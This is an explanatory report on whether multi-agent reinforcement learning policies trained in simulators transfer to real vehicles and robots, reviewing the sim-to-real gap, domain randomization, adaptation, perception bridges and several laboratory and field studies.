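# Do skills learned in simulated multi-agent environments transfer to real autonomous systems in transport, logistics and agriculture?

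## How agents are trained together in a simulator, and what counts as transfer

Multi-agent reinforcement learning produces control software for machines that share space with other decision-makers, such as cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse aisle, or a harvester and the truck beside it. Engineers build a virtual world, put several software-controlled vehicles or robots into it, and let a learning algorithm adjust their behaviour by trial and error until it scores well. They then load the result onto a real machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. The evidence on how often this step succeeds in transport, logistics and agriculture is rather uneven.

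Researchers train agents in simulators mostly for practical reasons. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, define a simulator as a program that encodes how a system behaves and plays that behaviour out. Its output is cheaper and quicker to obtain than measurements from the real system. Crashes in a simulator do no physical damage, which matters because a machine behaves more or less at random at the start of its training. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, add that current simulators run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. They also give the standard warning that control software can do very well in a simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that such software may be dangerous on a real robot.

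### Policies, rewards and games

In reinforcement learning an agent (the simulated car or robot) observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, written π, is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. The designer chooses the reward. A delivery robot might receive +10 for each parcel delivered, −5 for each bump and a tiny deduction for every second that passes. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the aim is a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most robotics work discounts later rewards, which gives

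J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E is the average over many runs and γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value. The learning algorithm changes the network's weights so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable.

The mathematics for a single learner assumes that the rest of the world follows fixed rules, however complicated. That assumption fails when several agents learn at once, because each agent's behaviour changes as it learns. The usual framework for this case is the Markov game, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, trace to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). It has n agents and a state of the world, and each agent has its own actions, partial observations and reward. The next state depends on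 the current state and the actions of all n agents. Agent i's expected return therefore depends on its own policy, πᵢ, and the policies of all the other agents, π₋ᵢ, and is written J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

That second argument makes transfer hard to reason about. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. If one always yields, the other's best policy is to go straight through, but the same policy causes a collision every time if the first robot never yields. The best policy for each robot therefore depends on what the other does, which keeps changing while both are learning. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), the classical reinforcement learning framework is inadequate here because it assumes a stationary environment without adaptive agents.

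The agents' rewards determine the type of game. In a fully cooperative game, all agents can share one reward function, while in a purely competitive (zero-sum) game, one agent's gain is another's loss. Most practical cases fall in between and are called general-sum. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, trained two robots to carry finished parts from machines to a storage area. Each robot earned reward for collecting and delivering parts and lost reward for collisions. Only a robot carrying nothing was penalised for parts left waiting, which gave it a reason to collect them. In a competitive case, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, gave a racing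 drone 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first.

### One training cycle

Each training cycle begins with a reset, when the simulator gives every agent a new starting point, usually a partly random one. In the factory study, the robots, machines and storage area could start anywhere in the central part of the arena, provided they were at least 2.1 metres apart. Many set-ups also vary friction, weight or sensor noise at the reset, a technique called domain randomization. Each policy then receives its own agent's observation and returns an action, and the simulator applies all the actions together and computes the next state. This repeats for hundreds of steps, and the program computes each agent's reward along the way. The learning algorithm then updates the policy, picks new opponents or partners, and starts the cycle again.

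In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones in 144 parallel copies of a simulator, with four drones in each. Training took 5,500 iterations and 200 million interactions with the environment, or about 36,000 per iteration, and ran for roughly 27 hours on a single graphics card.

Training methods differ mainly in who controls the other agents. In independent learning, each agent has its own policy and updates it from its own experience. A common variant adds a shared critic, a second network that estimates future reward from all the agents' observations. Engineers use the critic only during training, so that each robot can still act alone afterwards. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared otherwise similar methods with and without a shared critic on eight simulated team tasks.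 The independent learners matched or beat the others on seven. The researchers suspect this is because the robots in those tasks could mostly see one another anyway.

In self-play, current or earlier copies of the agent's own policy control its opponents or fellow road users. This removes the moving-target problem, at least for a while. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training for the video game StarCraft II, explains that once the program has drawn an opponent, it can treat that opponent as part of the environment and use an ordinary single-agent algorithm. But an agent that plays only against its latest copy can cycle through strategies without improving overall, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. A policy that plays rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then by one that plays scissors, then by rock again, and each beats the one before it. The usual remedy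 is to keep old copies and draw opponents from them as well. Geles and colleagues saved a copy every 100 iterations and drew copy number k with probability proportional to k^0.9, so with ten saved copies, the newest was drawn about eight times as often as the oldest.

Past copies of an agent may all share the same habits, so league play adds a pool of opponents trained in other ways. The idea became known through AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft II. In Geles and colleagues' version, opponents came from the learner's own past 75% of the time and otherwise from a pool of 20 fixed policies, four trained alone and sixteen by independent learning. These opponents are more varied than those in self-play, but they all come from the same simulator and include none of the people a real system might meet, such as cyclists or forklift drivers.

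### The gap between simulator and reality

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and its performance on the real system, measured on the same task:

gap(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π).

J may be the return or any other measure, provided that the same one is used in simulation and in the real world. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot might complete 98% of its runs in simulation and 81% in an actual building, a gap of 17 percentage points. The same gap looks worse as a failure rate, which rises from 2% to 19%. If the 81% comes from only 100 runs, chance alone could move it by about 8 points either way, so the gap might be 9 points or 25.

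*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signed difference. Aljalbout and colleagues take its absolute value and call it the performance gap, to distinguish it from the "reality gap", the mismatch between the simulated and real worlds. The distinction is useful because a policy can still perform well despite a good deal of mismatch. They state the objective of transfer as making the performance gap as small as possible. Taken literally, this cannot be quite right, because the owner of the building cares about J_real, and a robot that never leaves its charger has no gap, since it completes 0% of its runs in both worlds.

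The direction of the gap between simulated and real performance also matters, because real performance is sometimes better. Jain and colleagues trained teams of small wheeled robots in simulation to chase a more agile "prey" robot, then ran the policies on real machines. Averaged over five runs, the number of tags per run fell from 4.4 in simulation to 1.4 in reality with one learning method, and rose from 0.4 to 3.6 with another. Neither difference reaches two standard errors, though fifteen further real runs per method showed differences in the same directions. They attribute the differences to interactions between the robots, since small shifts in position could make the prey evade differently and change the rest of the chase. They conclude that simulating single robots accurately does not guarantee an accurate simulation of several.

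Where does the gap come from? Liu and colleagues divide its causes into observation, action, transition (how the world moves from one state to the next) and reward, and *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) has essentially the same four. For machines among other machines and people a slightly different division is more helpful. Physics and controls cover friction, tyres, batteries, motors and delays, that is, most of what falls under action and transition. Sensing covers the difference between the tidy positions a simulator can supply and what a camera or a laser scanner delivers. The third source is other agents. The four-part scheme has no separate place for them, and Aljalbout and colleagues list simulated humans under dynamics, with the remark that simulators usually reduce them to simplified agents with preset motions. That is formally correct, since to any one agent the others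 are part of how the world changes. But a better tyre model will do nothing about a driver who refuses to yield. (A mismatch of reward is a different kind of problem: the simulator scores something other than what the operator wants.)

One can separate the third source from the other two, at least on paper. Write ρ for the behaviour of everyone else. The gap is then

J_sim(π, ρ_sim) − J_real(π, ρ_real) = [J_sim(π, ρ_sim) − J_sim(π, ρ_real)] + [J_sim(π, ρ_real) − J_real(π, ρ_real)].

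The first bracket is the loss from meeting realistic other agents in an otherwise unchanged simulator, and the second is the further loss from physics and sensing. Suppose the delivery robot's success rate falls from 98% to 89% once its simulated corridors contain people who walk like the building's occupants. Then 9 of the 17 points lost are due to other agents and 8 to physics and sensing. But nobody has ρ_real in a form that runs inside a simulator, only models of it.

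### Four grades of evidence

Reports of success on "real robots" describe very different degrees of real-world use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) sorts results into six levels: simulation only, limited laboratory conditions, diverse laboratory conditions, confined real operation, diverse real operation, and commercial products. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

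| Grade | What it involves | Tang and colleagues' levels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Virtual machines only, including replays of real recordings | 0 |
| Laboratory hardware test | Real machines in a controlled space, often with external tracking of every position | 1–2 |
| Field trial | A time-limited test in the working environment: a public road, an active warehouse, a farm | 3–4 |
| Routine operation | Continuing commercial or public use, with outcomes recorded over time | 5, roughly |

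A test against replayed traffic is still a simulation, though it can look like real-world evidence because the recorded cars drove on real roads. In the replay, those cars follow their original paths whatever the policy does, and will hit a vehicle that has stopped where the road was clear in the recording. This makes the test only partly closed-loop. In a fully closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, including how the other vehicles behave.

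The factory study is an example of a current laboratory hardware test. Abdalwhab and colleagues moved their policy to two physical robots without further training (zero-shot transfer), and the robots navigated with onboard sensors instead of external tracking. The arena measured 6 by 6 metres, the arms were switched off, a laptop simulated the two machines, and there were seven runs of one minute each. These conditions were much simpler than a factory's, but this is real transfer and more than most studies attempt. According to the same paper, very little research on multi-robot navigation has reached real robots, and mainly in laboratories. A method reaches Tang and colleagues' top level simply by being part of a product. Routine operation also requires a record of outcomes, because without one a deployment provides little evidence about safety or cost.

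### What a result has to show

The first condition for counting a robot fleet's success as evidence about multi-agent training is that the deployed policy itself learned among other learning agents. Training with earlier copies of the same policy meets this condition, even though those copies are no longer learning, but training with scripted traffic does not. Tang and colleagues note that many robot soccer teams train a policy for a single robot and then copy it to several. This doesn't meet the condition, even though the matches involve many agents.

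Meeting this condition shows that a skill learned in company can survive the move to reality. Crediting the company with the skill takes something further, namely a comparison with a policy trained alone:

benefit = J_real(π trained with others) − J_real(π trained alone),

with the simulator, the randomization, the machine and the amount of training held equal. If the delivery robot's solitary twin completes 80% of its runs in the same building, then training among others has earned one point, however good 81% may look. If the twin completes 60%, it has earned 21.

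It is hard to isolate the effect of training with other agents. Pasumarti and colleagues wanted to add an opponent and also replace the usual reward for steady progress along the track with a reward for winning. They therefore trained four kinds of policy, alone or against an opponent and with either type of reward, which lets readers separate the effects of the two changes. A policy trained alone should also be able to perceive the agents it will meet later. In Geles and colleagues' comparison, the policies trained alone received no information about opponents, so their higher crash rate reflects this missing information as well as the lack of opponents during training.

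The comparison is also graded separately from the deployment, because a method can run on real robots but be compared with alternatives only in simulation. Abdalwhab and colleagues compared their method only with other multi-agent methods, and only in simulation, so their tests on real robots show that it transfers but not whether joint training helped. Geles and colleagues included policies trained alone in their comparison, but again only in simulation. In the real flights they report, the league-trained policy flew against itself and a human pilot.

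## Errors in the simulated physics and controls

Errors in physics and controls are the part of the sim-to-real gap that engineers can measure most directly, because they can send the same command to the simulated machine and the real one and compare the results. Most of the individual errors are small, but they add up. If a robot has two driven wheels 10 cm apart and one turns 1% faster than the simulator assumes, the robot follows a slight curve instead of a straight line. Its sideways error grows with the square of the distance, reaching about 5 cm after one metre, 20 cm after two and 45 cm after three.

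A policy that observes its own position will steer back when it goes off course, so errors of this kind rarely grow unchecked if feedback arrives in time. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a car moving at 2 m/s is 20 cm past the position its policy is acting on, and a late correction can overshoot and require another.

Some of the errors also change while the machine works. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of battery voltage, which drops under load and with age, reducing the torque the motors can deliver. Simulators rarely model this. Parts also wear and warm up, and friction varies from one patch of floor to the next. Simulators simplify contact between objects and advance in discrete time steps, each of which adds a small numerical error. Simulating several machines together introduces further errors, for example in the effect of the air that one drone pushes down onto another,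 and especially in timing, because many training simulators move every agent at the same instant.

### How much a small error can cost

A result known as the simulation lemma puts a ceiling on the loss. Suppose that the rewards are the same in both worlds and lie between 0 and R_max. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε in total variation, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. Then

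|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γεR_max / (1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because it arises from two separate sums. At worst, a single wrong transition replaces the best possible future with the worst, reducing the return by R_max/(1 − γ). Since a wrong transition happens with probability at most ε, each step adds at most γεR_max/(1 − γ) to the loss. Summing these losses over all later steps, with discounting, gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

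With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the highest possible return is 100. An error of ε = 0.001 per step then allows a difference of 9.9, or about a tenth of the maximum. With ε = 0.02 the formula gives 198, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the usual proof, which lets the same probability go astray more than once. Their corrected bound, in the notation used here, is

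R_max/(1 − γ) − R_max/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which comes to 9.0 for ε = 0.001 and 66 for ε = 0.02. No smaller bound is possible, because they construct a pair of worlds that reaches it.

That pair of worlds also shows why the bound is a poor forecast. In one world the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step, while in the other it has a probability ε at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. A delivery robot whose wheel slips usually loses a second and carries on. The bound also takes ε from the worst state, even if the policy never enters it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits, but its constant is twice as large.

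Another drawback of total variation for robots is that it ignores distance. If a deterministic simulator places the robot one millimetre from its real position, the simulated and real next-state distributions do not overlap, so ε = 1 and the corrected bound allows a loss of 99 out of 100. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, instead measure the average distance between the simulated and real next states. Their bound is γLε/(1 − γ), where ε is now a distance and L is the most that the expected return can change per unit of displacement. This bound is much more sensible on an open floor, but beside a shelf a few millimetres separate a clean pass from a collision, so L becomes very large.

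The combined error also grows with the number of robots. If each robot's motion has an independent error of 0.001, ten robots together have an error of about 0.01, and the corrected ceiling on the loss rises from 9 to about 50. The actual loss may be far lower, but a simulator accurate enough for one robot may be too inaccurate for ten.

### Fitting the simulator to the machine

System identification adjusts the simulator until it reproduces the real machine's behaviour. Engineers move the robot in ways that expose modelling errors and record its commands and responses. They then replay the commands in the simulator, while an optimization program searches for the values of mass, friction, motor strength and delay that best reproduce the recorded responses. Policy training starts only after this. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes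 an optional step in which a learned model corrects any remaining mismatch.

Fitting a learned model of a robot's motors takes time on the real machine, and one session may not be enough. According to *TAM* (2026), these models may need refitting when the hardware or payload moves outside the recorded conditions. This would be inconvenient with a forklift or a grain trailer, whose load changes all day.

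Fitting the simulator to real data also cannot add an effect that its equations leave out, and small remaining errors can matter. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers matched a robot arm's simulated and real joint movements to within 2 degrees, yet the remaining errors still caused failures in a delicate task that involved flipping a drawer. They first had to make the control software identical in simulation and on the real robot, because the simulator by default computed one quantity differently from the real controller. Software differences like this can look like errors in the simulated physics.

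### Training across a range of simulators

Domain randomization accepts that the simulator is wrong. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain property, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the best average return over all the simulators that result:

maximize over π: E[ J(π; ξ) ], with the properties ξ drawn from the chosen ranges.

Randomizing the simulated physics during training needs no data from the real machine, but it makes training harder, and engineers still choose the ranges largely by trial and error. *GzDRL* (2026) tested the method on a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum. Varying mass, inertia and motor timing by up to 10% lowered the average reward during training from 428 to 398. But over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained with this variation averaged 643, while the one trained without it averaged 440. The tests took place in the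 simulator, with the same kind of variation as in training, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of error.

Training a policy on too wide a range of simulated conditions makes it overcautious. Suppose a car must be able to stop within 10 metres. It can do so from about 12.5 m/s on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only from about 6.3 m/s on a surface with a coefficient of 0.2. A policy that cannot tell which surface it is on has to choose one speed for both. If a crash carries a heavy penalty, the policy learns to drive at the lower speed, even when slippery surfaces are uncommon in training, because crashes on them would reduce its average reward more than faster driving on dry asphalt would raise it. The car then drives on dry asphalt at half the speed it safely could. Widening the range to include conditions that the car will never meet makes the policy more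 cautious without making the car safer.

Results on robots mostly fit this account. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), which tested racing quadcopters in real flights at up to 10 m/s, some randomization made the policies more robust, but too much made them slower. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of randomization ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was lowest with the intermediate ranges (0.20 m/s), higher with the wide ones (0.27 m/s) and highest with the narrow ones (0.35 m/s). The choice of which properties to randomize also matters. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports good experience with using wide ranges for only a few properties, and no clear benefit from randomizing motor gains.

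It seems best to combine the two methods. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. He and Xu's *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early case consistent with this advice. Randomization alone did not get a four-legged robot's policy to work on the real machine, and the researchers had to improve the motor model first. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) examines a related approach, which fits the randomization ranges to recordings from the real system.

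### Adapting and retraining on the real machine

The car in the example drives slowly because it cannot distinguish dry asphalt from a slippery surface. Adaptation during operation is meant to provide that missing information. The policy receives a short history of observations and actions, from which a second network estimates the conditions the machine is operating in. The engineer trains both networks in randomized simulation. During use, the estimate updates while the networks' weights stay fixed. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that adapts in this way within a fraction of a second.

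But the machine has to sense a disturbance before it can respond, and its first moments in a new place are the riskiest. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, therefore make the policy cautious at first and relax it as its estimate of the conditions improves. They tested the method on a car-following task with a safety-cost limit of 20. In 64 new environments its average cost was 16.8, against 21.6 for domain randomization and 31.0 for training under a single condition. Its reward was also lower than domain randomization's, 365 against 405. These "deployment" tests were themselves run in simulation. The safety argument also assumes that real conditions lie within the training range and do not change during use, so it does not cover a road that suddenly turns icy. The quadcopter researchers also tried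 adaptation and found no improvement.

Fine-tuning uses data from the real machine to change the policy. The most direct method is to continue training on that machine. He and Xu cite a robot arm that succeeded in 70% of its grasps when trained only in simulation and in 91% after fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps, which was comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real attempts. A less direct method is to record the policy running on the real robot, use the recordings to learn a correction to the simulator, and continue training in the corrected simulator, so that most of the trial and error happens in simulation.

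Mixing simulated and real data from the start may work better than fine-tuning in simulation first and in reality second. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study of robots pushing objects in which it did. Simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. Real data are especially hard to collect and keep current for a fleet, because all the robots have to run at once, someone has to separate and reset them after a collision, and recordings go out of date as the other robots' policies change.

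Evidence for each of these methods also tends to come from the laboratory that developed it. He and Xu surveyed research outside autonomous driving and graded 185 claims of successful transfer. Only 15 of those claims came with a report of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication.

### Tests with several robots

Five studies from 2022 to 2026 ran jointly trained policies on several real machines, all in laboratories. None compared them with a policy trained alone, so the studies show how well the skills transfer but not what joint training added.

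The earliest study, *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (Candela, Parada and colleagues, 2022), used Duckietown, a miniature town for small two-wheeled robots. Three robots with top speeds of 0.3 to 0.5 m/s circled a track that had three parked cars on it, while eight external cameras tracked every position to within half a millimetre. The researchers trained one policy without randomization, one with medium randomization (±20% for steering and motor gain) and one with wide randomization (±50%), and ran each 30 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The policy without randomization scored best in simulation but worst on the real robots. The medium one scored best in reality, earning almost twice the reward of a hand-written driving rule.

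The policy trained with wide randomization ranges was the slowest, but it had the fewest collisions and left the track least often. It came second only because of the reward weights, which made the penalty for one time step in collision equal to the reward for ten steps at 0.5 m/s. An operator more concerned about crashes might well have preferred it. Duckietown's *Sim2Real Transfer of Multi-Agent Policies for Self-Driving* credits randomization with a 90% reduction in the reality gap, but part of that reduction comes from slightly lower scores in simulation, which narrow the gap without improving real-world performance.

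Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, added an intermediate stage to this kind of test. They trained policies in a simple simulator, then ran them without further training in a "digital twin" (a more detailed simulator fitted to recordings of the real cars) and on the cars themselves. The cars are 1:18-scale models, 22 cm long, and usually drive at less than 2 m/s. An overhead camera supplies their positions. Three cars drove for 18 seconds per run, with 27 runs at each stage.

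| Stage | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane per 100 m | Mean distance from lane centre | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 46.0 m | 5.0 cm | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 m | 4.1 cm | 0.77 m/s |
| Real cars | 4.49 | 41.1 m | 4.4 cm | 0.73 m/s |

Collisions rose almost sixfold from the training simulator to the digital twin and doubled again on the real cars, a twelvefold increase overall. Lane keeping, however, was better on the real cars than in the training simulator. Beerwerth and colleagues attribute this to an extra controller in the digital twin and the real cars, which smooths the policy's commands. The training simulator and the digital twin therefore differ in both physics and control system, so only the comparison between the digital twin and the real cars is like for like. The increase in collisions between those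 two is less certain, because runs varied a great deal and the difference is a little under two standard errors.

These policies drove poorly even in the training simulator, where they spent nearly half the distance outside their lane. They had trained only on the intersection but then had to drive the whole map. Preliminary runs with five real cars produced so many collisions that the researchers used only three, so the figures describe the easier case.

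Three other studies focus on timing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained laboratory robots that carry hollow blocks and folding ramps. A robot takes about a second to move one block's length from a standstill, less if it is already moving and more if it has to turn. In the training simulator, however, all the robots finished their actions at the same moment. In the real world, some robots are still busy when others are ready for the next action, and the team gets into situations that never came up in training.

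Their remedy, out-of-distribution state initialization, is to run an ordinary trained policy in a slower, more realistic simulator in which actions take different amounts of time. The researchers save some of the unfamiliar situations that result and retrain the policy with these as starting points. On a task of spelling out three letters with blocks, success rose from 14 to 20 out of 30 episodes, and to 23 with domain randomization. The paper presents the rise from 14 to 20 as a 20% improvement in "Sim2Real performance", but the researchers measured it in the second simulator, not on the robots, and six extra successes in 30 could be partly luck. The evidence from the real robots is qualitative. They built the letters, and in a competitive game one team carried a block into the other's area to obstruct it, as it had in simulation.

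Messages between vehicles can also arrive late. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) used 1/10-scale cars with onboard laser scanners and cameras. They measured Wi-Fi delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds and trained the policies with varying delays. The cars exchanged messages only five times a second, so information could be 200 milliseconds old even without Wi-Fi delay. A "safety shield" checked each command and changed it as little as possible to keep a safe distance. On a miniature three-lane highway, this system had no collisions with zero, one or two obstacles, while a policy trained with domain randomization had 2 collisions with no obstacles, 3 with one and 5 with two.

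In 50 simulated episodes with a fixed delay, the full system collided 2 times, compared with 15 times without delay training and 42 times without the shield. The shield therefore probably helped at least as much as the delay training. The full system's two collisions show that the paper's "formal safety guarantees" depend on assumptions that do not always hold. For the real cars, the paper gives collision counts but not the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate collision rates.

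Liu, Zhang and colleagues, whose distance-based bound appears earlier in this report, try to keep physical errors from affecting the policy. The policy chooses from a short list of actions such as "ahead 0.20 m", and an onboard controller measures and corrects the movement until the vehicle has gone that far. A coordinator tells the vehicles to start only once all of them have reported that they are ready. The researchers tested this method on two ground vehicles with a nominal top speed of about 1 m/s. An external motion-capture system supplied each vehicle's position, and an onboard laser scanner mapped the obstacles.

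With Liu, Zhang and colleagues' method, vehicles commanded to move 0.20 m moved 0.194 m on average, compared with 0.134 m with domain randomization and about 0.14 m with two adaptation methods. Over four navigation tasks with ten trials each, their method succeeded 36 times with no collisions, while domain randomization succeeded 14 times and the adaptation methods 20 and 21 times. This is the clearest improvement on real machines in the five studies, though the comparison changes the type of action, the controller and the synchronization together. The controller can also correct a step only as accurately as it can measure one, and few warehouses or farms have motion capture. The vehicles wait for one another, which made the tasks take longer and requires every vehicle to be on the same network, excluding pedestrians and other companies' machines.

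## From simulated object lists to real cameras and sensors

The fastest driving simulators give each agent a list of the objects around it at every step, without rendering images. The list includes each object's position, speed, heading, size and type, plus the nearby lanes and traffic lights. Gigaflow, a large self-play driving simulator, uses observations of this kind. A real car has to infer the same information from camera images, sometimes combined with laser or radar measurements. A warehouse robot or a tractor has to do the same unless outside equipment supplies the positions, as motion capture does in drone races.

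Simulators use object lists because realistic images are slow to produce. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 175,000 steps a second with object lists and 30 with realistic images from all of a car's cameras. At those rates, 25 billion steps of self-play would take about 40 hours with lists and 26 years with images.

The simulated list is also exact and complete, which real perception never is. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, and the turn takes 5 seconds. An oncoming van is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 m/s, so it will arrive in 4 seconds, and a policy with the exact list waits. If the perception software puts the van's speed at 10 m/s, the van seems to be 6 seconds away and the same policy turns into its path. Late detection can also cause this mistake. If the software needs half a second of images to confirm the van is there,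 the car may already be moving when the van enters the list. In both cases the policy's rule for accepting a gap is sound, but the policy learned it using lists that had no errors.

### A perception module in front of the planner

The most direct remedy is to rebuild the object list. One program finds objects in the camera images, a second compares successive images to estimate speeds, and a third supplies the lanes. The planner receives the results in the same format as in the simulator. Engineers can inspect the list when something goes wrong and change the camera without retraining the planner.

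The drawback is that the perception module and the planner are trained separately. A detector's training typically penalises a missed car in much the same way whether the car is parked across the street or about to cross the vehicle's path. The planner, trained only on clean object lists, may react badly to noisy ones. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded street scenes as images. Its score, given here from 0 to 100, rises with the share of the route completed and falls with collisions and departures from the road. With the same recorded frames and computing budget, a perception module feeding the self-play planner scored 36.1 on one group of scenes, a new image network trained to fit the planner directly scored 57.4, and imitating the recorded human drivers scored 20.6. With true object lists, the planner scored 64.7.

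Xiong and colleagues' result is limited evidence against perception modules, because they tested only one, with a planner that had not been trained on faulty object lists. Engineers can include faulty lists in the training, as He, Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi did in *DriveZero* (2026). They trained a planner on their own driving logs, let it control some of the surrounding vehicles as well, and added recorded errors from the cars' perception software to its object lists. They then installed it in a small fleet, where it drove in real traffic, including on a crowded urban road. By the definitions used here, this is a field trial of a policy trained partly by self-play. The paper doesn't give the distance driven, the number of interventions or a comparison with another policy, so it shows that such a system can work on a road but not how well it works.

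*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case in more detail. Its policy was the only learner in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and trained among scripted cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, so its success is not evidence for or against multi-agent training. The paper does show what a bridge from simulated to real perception involves. In CARLA the policy originally received a perfect overhead map of its surroundings. On the vehicle, a standard image-recognition network labels each pixel from one front camera as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto a flat ground plane to make a similar map, 20 metres on each side. A second bridge replaces direct steering and throttle commands with a desired curvature and speed, which a conventional controller converts into commands for the particular vehicle.

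In CARLA, the original policy completed 57% of its test routes. Success fell to 37% with the new controls and to 27% once the camera-based map replaced the perfect one, even after further training on such maps. The original policy completed 20% when given the camera-based map without that training. The map was rough, with a 35% overlap between its road area and the true road area (the shared area divided by the combined area) and less than 1% for vehicles and pedestrians.

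The researchers then put the policy into a full-size electric Ford van without further training and ran 20 trials of each of three tasks. The van succeeded 18 times at following a car, 16 times at passing a stationary obstacle and 15 times at a stop sign, in some cases with a pedestrian near the crossing. A second simulator-trained policy, with a different reward but the same bridges, succeeded 14, 5 and 2 times on the same tasks. Performance therefore depended on what the policy had learned in simulation as well as on the bridges.

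Success was higher on the road than in CARLA only because the tasks were much easier, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the sim-to-real gap. All trials took place on one day, on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, along a recorded route, with a safety driver on board and a speed cap of 15 km/h. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would cross the full 20-metre width of the map in 1.4 seconds. The samples are also small, so 15 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The policy completed at most 10% of the routes in simulated towns it had not trained in.

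### A camera-based student that copies a privileged teacher

Teacher–student distillation avoids rebuilding the object list. Engineers first use reinforcement learning to train a "privileged" teacher, a policy that receives the exact object list. They then train a second policy, the student, to reproduce the teacher's choices from camera images of the same scenes. The finished vehicle runs only the student.

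It matters whose driving supplies the scenes. If the student learns only from scenes that the teacher reached, it never learns what to do after a small mistake of its own, and the mistakes add up. In on-policy distillation the student drives during training and the teacher supplies the right answer for wherever the student ends up:

minimize over θ: E[ L( π_student(image; θ), π_teacher(object list) ) ],

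where L measures the disagreement between the two, θ stands for the student's network weights, and E averages over the scenes that the student's own driving produces.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator called Gigapixel, built for this purpose. It draws vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists as plain boxes, lanes as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. The images are crude, but Gigapixel runs at 50,000 agent steps a second on one graphics card, roughly a thousand times as fast as HUGSIM's renderer. Their system goes from object lists to camera images in three stages.

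1. A small teacher network learns by self-play from object lists, over 25 billion agent steps. The starting scenes come from 335,000 recordings in nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths.
2. The student controls every vehicle in the box world, using only the rendered images. At each point a copy of the simulator runs ahead with the teacher in control, and the path the teacher takes becomes the student's target. In a test with a small network, this method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning directly from images.
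3. The researchers pair real camera images with box renderings of the same moments. They freeze the planning part of the student and train only its image-processing part, until a real image produces nearly the same internal signals as the matching rendering.

A simpler version of the student scored 33.2 on HUGSIM. Its score fell to 18.5 when the researchers stopped matching the internal signals, and to 15.8 when they also let the planning part change. When the student trained as the only learner in each scene, it scored 30.1. This 3.1-point drop from 33.2 is one of the few direct estimates of what training among other learners adds, though it comes from a simulator. Rowe and colleagues attribute the difference partly to more varied encounters and partly to extra data, since every vehicle in a scene supplies training examples.

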